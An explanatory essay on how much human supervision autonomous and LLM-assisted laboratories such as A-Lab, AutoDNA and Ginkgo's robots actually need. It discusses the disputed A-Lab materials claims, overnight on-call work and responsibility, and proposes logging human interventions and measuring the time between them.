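Repairs are probably less reliable when the student is half asleep. In the Livermore and Nottingham teleoperation trials, participants succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time, but they were awake and knew a fault was coming. Even on nights when nothing breaks, the student has to stay within reach of a laptop.

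During the day, A-Lab's researchers improve the machines, set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. Early on, they had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it. A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. If a researcher used to make one sample a day and spend ten minutes studying its X-ray pattern, studying 100 samples a day with the same care would take nearly 17 hours, so people have to rely on the software for most of the interpretation.

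### When the machines work and the claim fails

That interpretation was the main point of dispute in A-Lab's best-known paper. The paper, published in *Nature* in 2023, reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026.

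Much of the criticism concerned the order of the atoms. A-Lab's targets came from computer predictions in which each kind of metal atom has its own places in the crystal. In many real materials, two metals share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, often differing only in a few weak peaks. Software that looks for the predicted crystal may therefore report a success when the furnace has made a known disordered material. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

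This kind of error can occur even when the robots weigh the right powders and heat them correctly, because the software can still misidentify the product. No alert would have woken the student, since nothing was jammed or spilled. Even a perfect record of 17 days without human help would not have been evidence that the materials were new.

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recounts that people later confirmed the findings of Adam, the yeast-genetics robot, in manual experiments, which gave those findings stronger support. The AutoDNA group could check the result of its storage test against the original sentence, which it already knew. A new material has no known answer to compare it with, so someone has to rule out the alternatives. For A-Lab, the most important human contribution came from outside chemists after the run ended, so a count of interventions during the run would not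 have included it.

### Should people leave the robots alone?

The best argument for less supervision is that it saves time. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours available. If AutoDNA could run only while someone was in the room, its 162.9-hour experiment would take about four weeks, assuming the chemistry could be paused every evening. According to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*, one synthetic biology project can require hundreds of design, build and test cycles over months or years.

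Robots also make very large experiments practical. Someone who prepared 100 protein mixtures a day would need 360 working days to make 36,000, and would probably make more mistakes late in a shift. Machines repeat movements more consistently, but they also repeat the error when a setting is wrong. In AutoDNA's genetic test on eight samples, the robots' readings were statistically equivalent to those of people working by hand, but the test didn't show that the robots were more consistent. Using robots also means that fewer people breathe fine powders or handle corrosive liquids, even if the robots are no more accurate.

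The main argument against reducing supervision is that undetected errors can affect many samples. A-Lab stops when something jams, but a mislabelled bottle of powder could go into hundreds of samples before anyone noticed. If a lab works 100 times faster than a person and nobody checks the data for a day, a mistake could affect as many samples as 100 days of manual work.

The loss of skill that Bainbridge described would take longer to appear. Today's on-call students may have prepared such samples themselves, but their successors may know the process only from alerts and video. A laboratory could have each newcomer do the experiment by hand a few times, which would take up some robot time but also provide manual results for comparison.

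Responsibility for a decision made at night may also be unclear. Suppose a student restarts a stalled run at 3 a.m. and damages a furnace. The student gave the command, but a professor set up the rota, engineers wrote the alert, and an LLM agent chose the experiment. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task from the operator who approves steps or takes over on their behalf. A laboratory could apply this distinction by letting anyone on call stop a run but requiring a named person's permission to restart one that involves heat or a scarce sample.

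Zhu and Cai also warn that a system may still be autonomous even if a person steps in, and that an override button doesn't prove anyone has effective control. A lab can say it has "a human on call" whether the student responsible answers an alert in two minutes or sleeps through it.

### Counting the interventions

"Minimal human intervention" could describe both a laboratory that can be left alone for days and one that can't, because it doesn't specify when help is needed. Two laboratories could each need two hours of human help in seven days. In the first, a technician refills everything on Monday morning, and the laboratory runs unattended for the rest of the week. In the second, someone has to be available day and night because a stuck rack takes five minutes to free every seven hours.

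Percentages can mislead in a similar way. If one protein mixture in 1,000 needed a person, the Ginkgo robots would have handled 99.9 percent of them unaided. Over 36,000 mixtures, a person would still have had to step in 36 times, or once every 40 hours on average if the experiments took two months.

For night work, it would be more useful to know the average time between unplanned interventions:

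$$T = \frac{H}{U}$$

Here *H* is the number of hours the laboratory ran and *U* is the number of times someone had to step in unexpectedly. If faults occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without a call is

$$P = e^{-t/T}$$

If AutoDNA's week had included two unplanned repairs, the average gap between repairs would have been about 81 hours, and about 86 percent of 12-hour nights would have passed without one. With ten repairs, the average gap would have been about 16 hours, and fewer than half of the nights would have passed without one. A paper could describe either week as a successful run with minimal intervention. These estimates are rough because real faults tend to cluster.

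The reason for an intervention can matter more than its length. Refilling the right bottle takes time but doesn't affect the result, while a ten-second decision to discount a strange reading may change the experiment's conclusion. A record of interventions should also include work done before the run. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* grades laboratories partly by the tasks left to people, and at its first level of automation, a scientist still has to debug the protocol after moving it to the robot. A paper that leaves out this debugging will make the laboratory look more independent than it is.

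A short form could cover most of this. The table shows one completed for the four laboratories, with a dash for each entry that is still open.

| | AutoDNA | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Chalmers | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 162.9 hours, 9,365 steps | Two or six months, over 36,000 mixtures | Tests of hypotheses about five amino acids | Day and night, for about three years |
| Setting goals | Users chose the message to store, and put yield before speed in an earlier test | People asked for cheaper protein | People set the scope and chose the hypotheses | People set the direction of research |
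| Preparing | People built the platform and saved a working procedure | People supplied new reagents | People collected known facts about yeast | People built and improved the machines |
| Approving protocols | No human approval described | Human overseers, exact role — | People set safety limits, approval of each protocol — | — |
| Refilling and moving | Refills, number — | — | Refills and plate transfers, number — | Alert when an ingredient runs out, number — |
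| Repairing | Maintenance, number — | — | — | Jams and spills, sometimes from home, number — |
| Judging results | Software decoded the text, and people probably ran the gels | — | People interpreted the wider significance | Software interpreted the data, and outside chemists disputed the claims |
| Total human time | — | — | — | — |

The gaps are largest in the rows on refilling and repairing, which matter most for leaving a laboratory alone overnight. Laboratories could fill these gaps with little extra work by keeping a log during the run. An entry might read "02:14, remote, 11 minutes, jammed rack, unplanned, one sample discarded." The log should also list on-call hours separately from hours worked.

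The log of human interventions shouldn't depend on the LLM alone. In Riddle (2026), *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls her surprise at first seeing a laboratory notebook entry written by the model. Such entries save people work, but a model can't record a technician's help unless someone or something reports it. If a technician straightens a plate and the model receives no report, the notebook may wrongly describe the run as needing no help. Door sensors, robot pause records and remote login records would catch many of these interventions automatically, and the technician could briefly add the reason.
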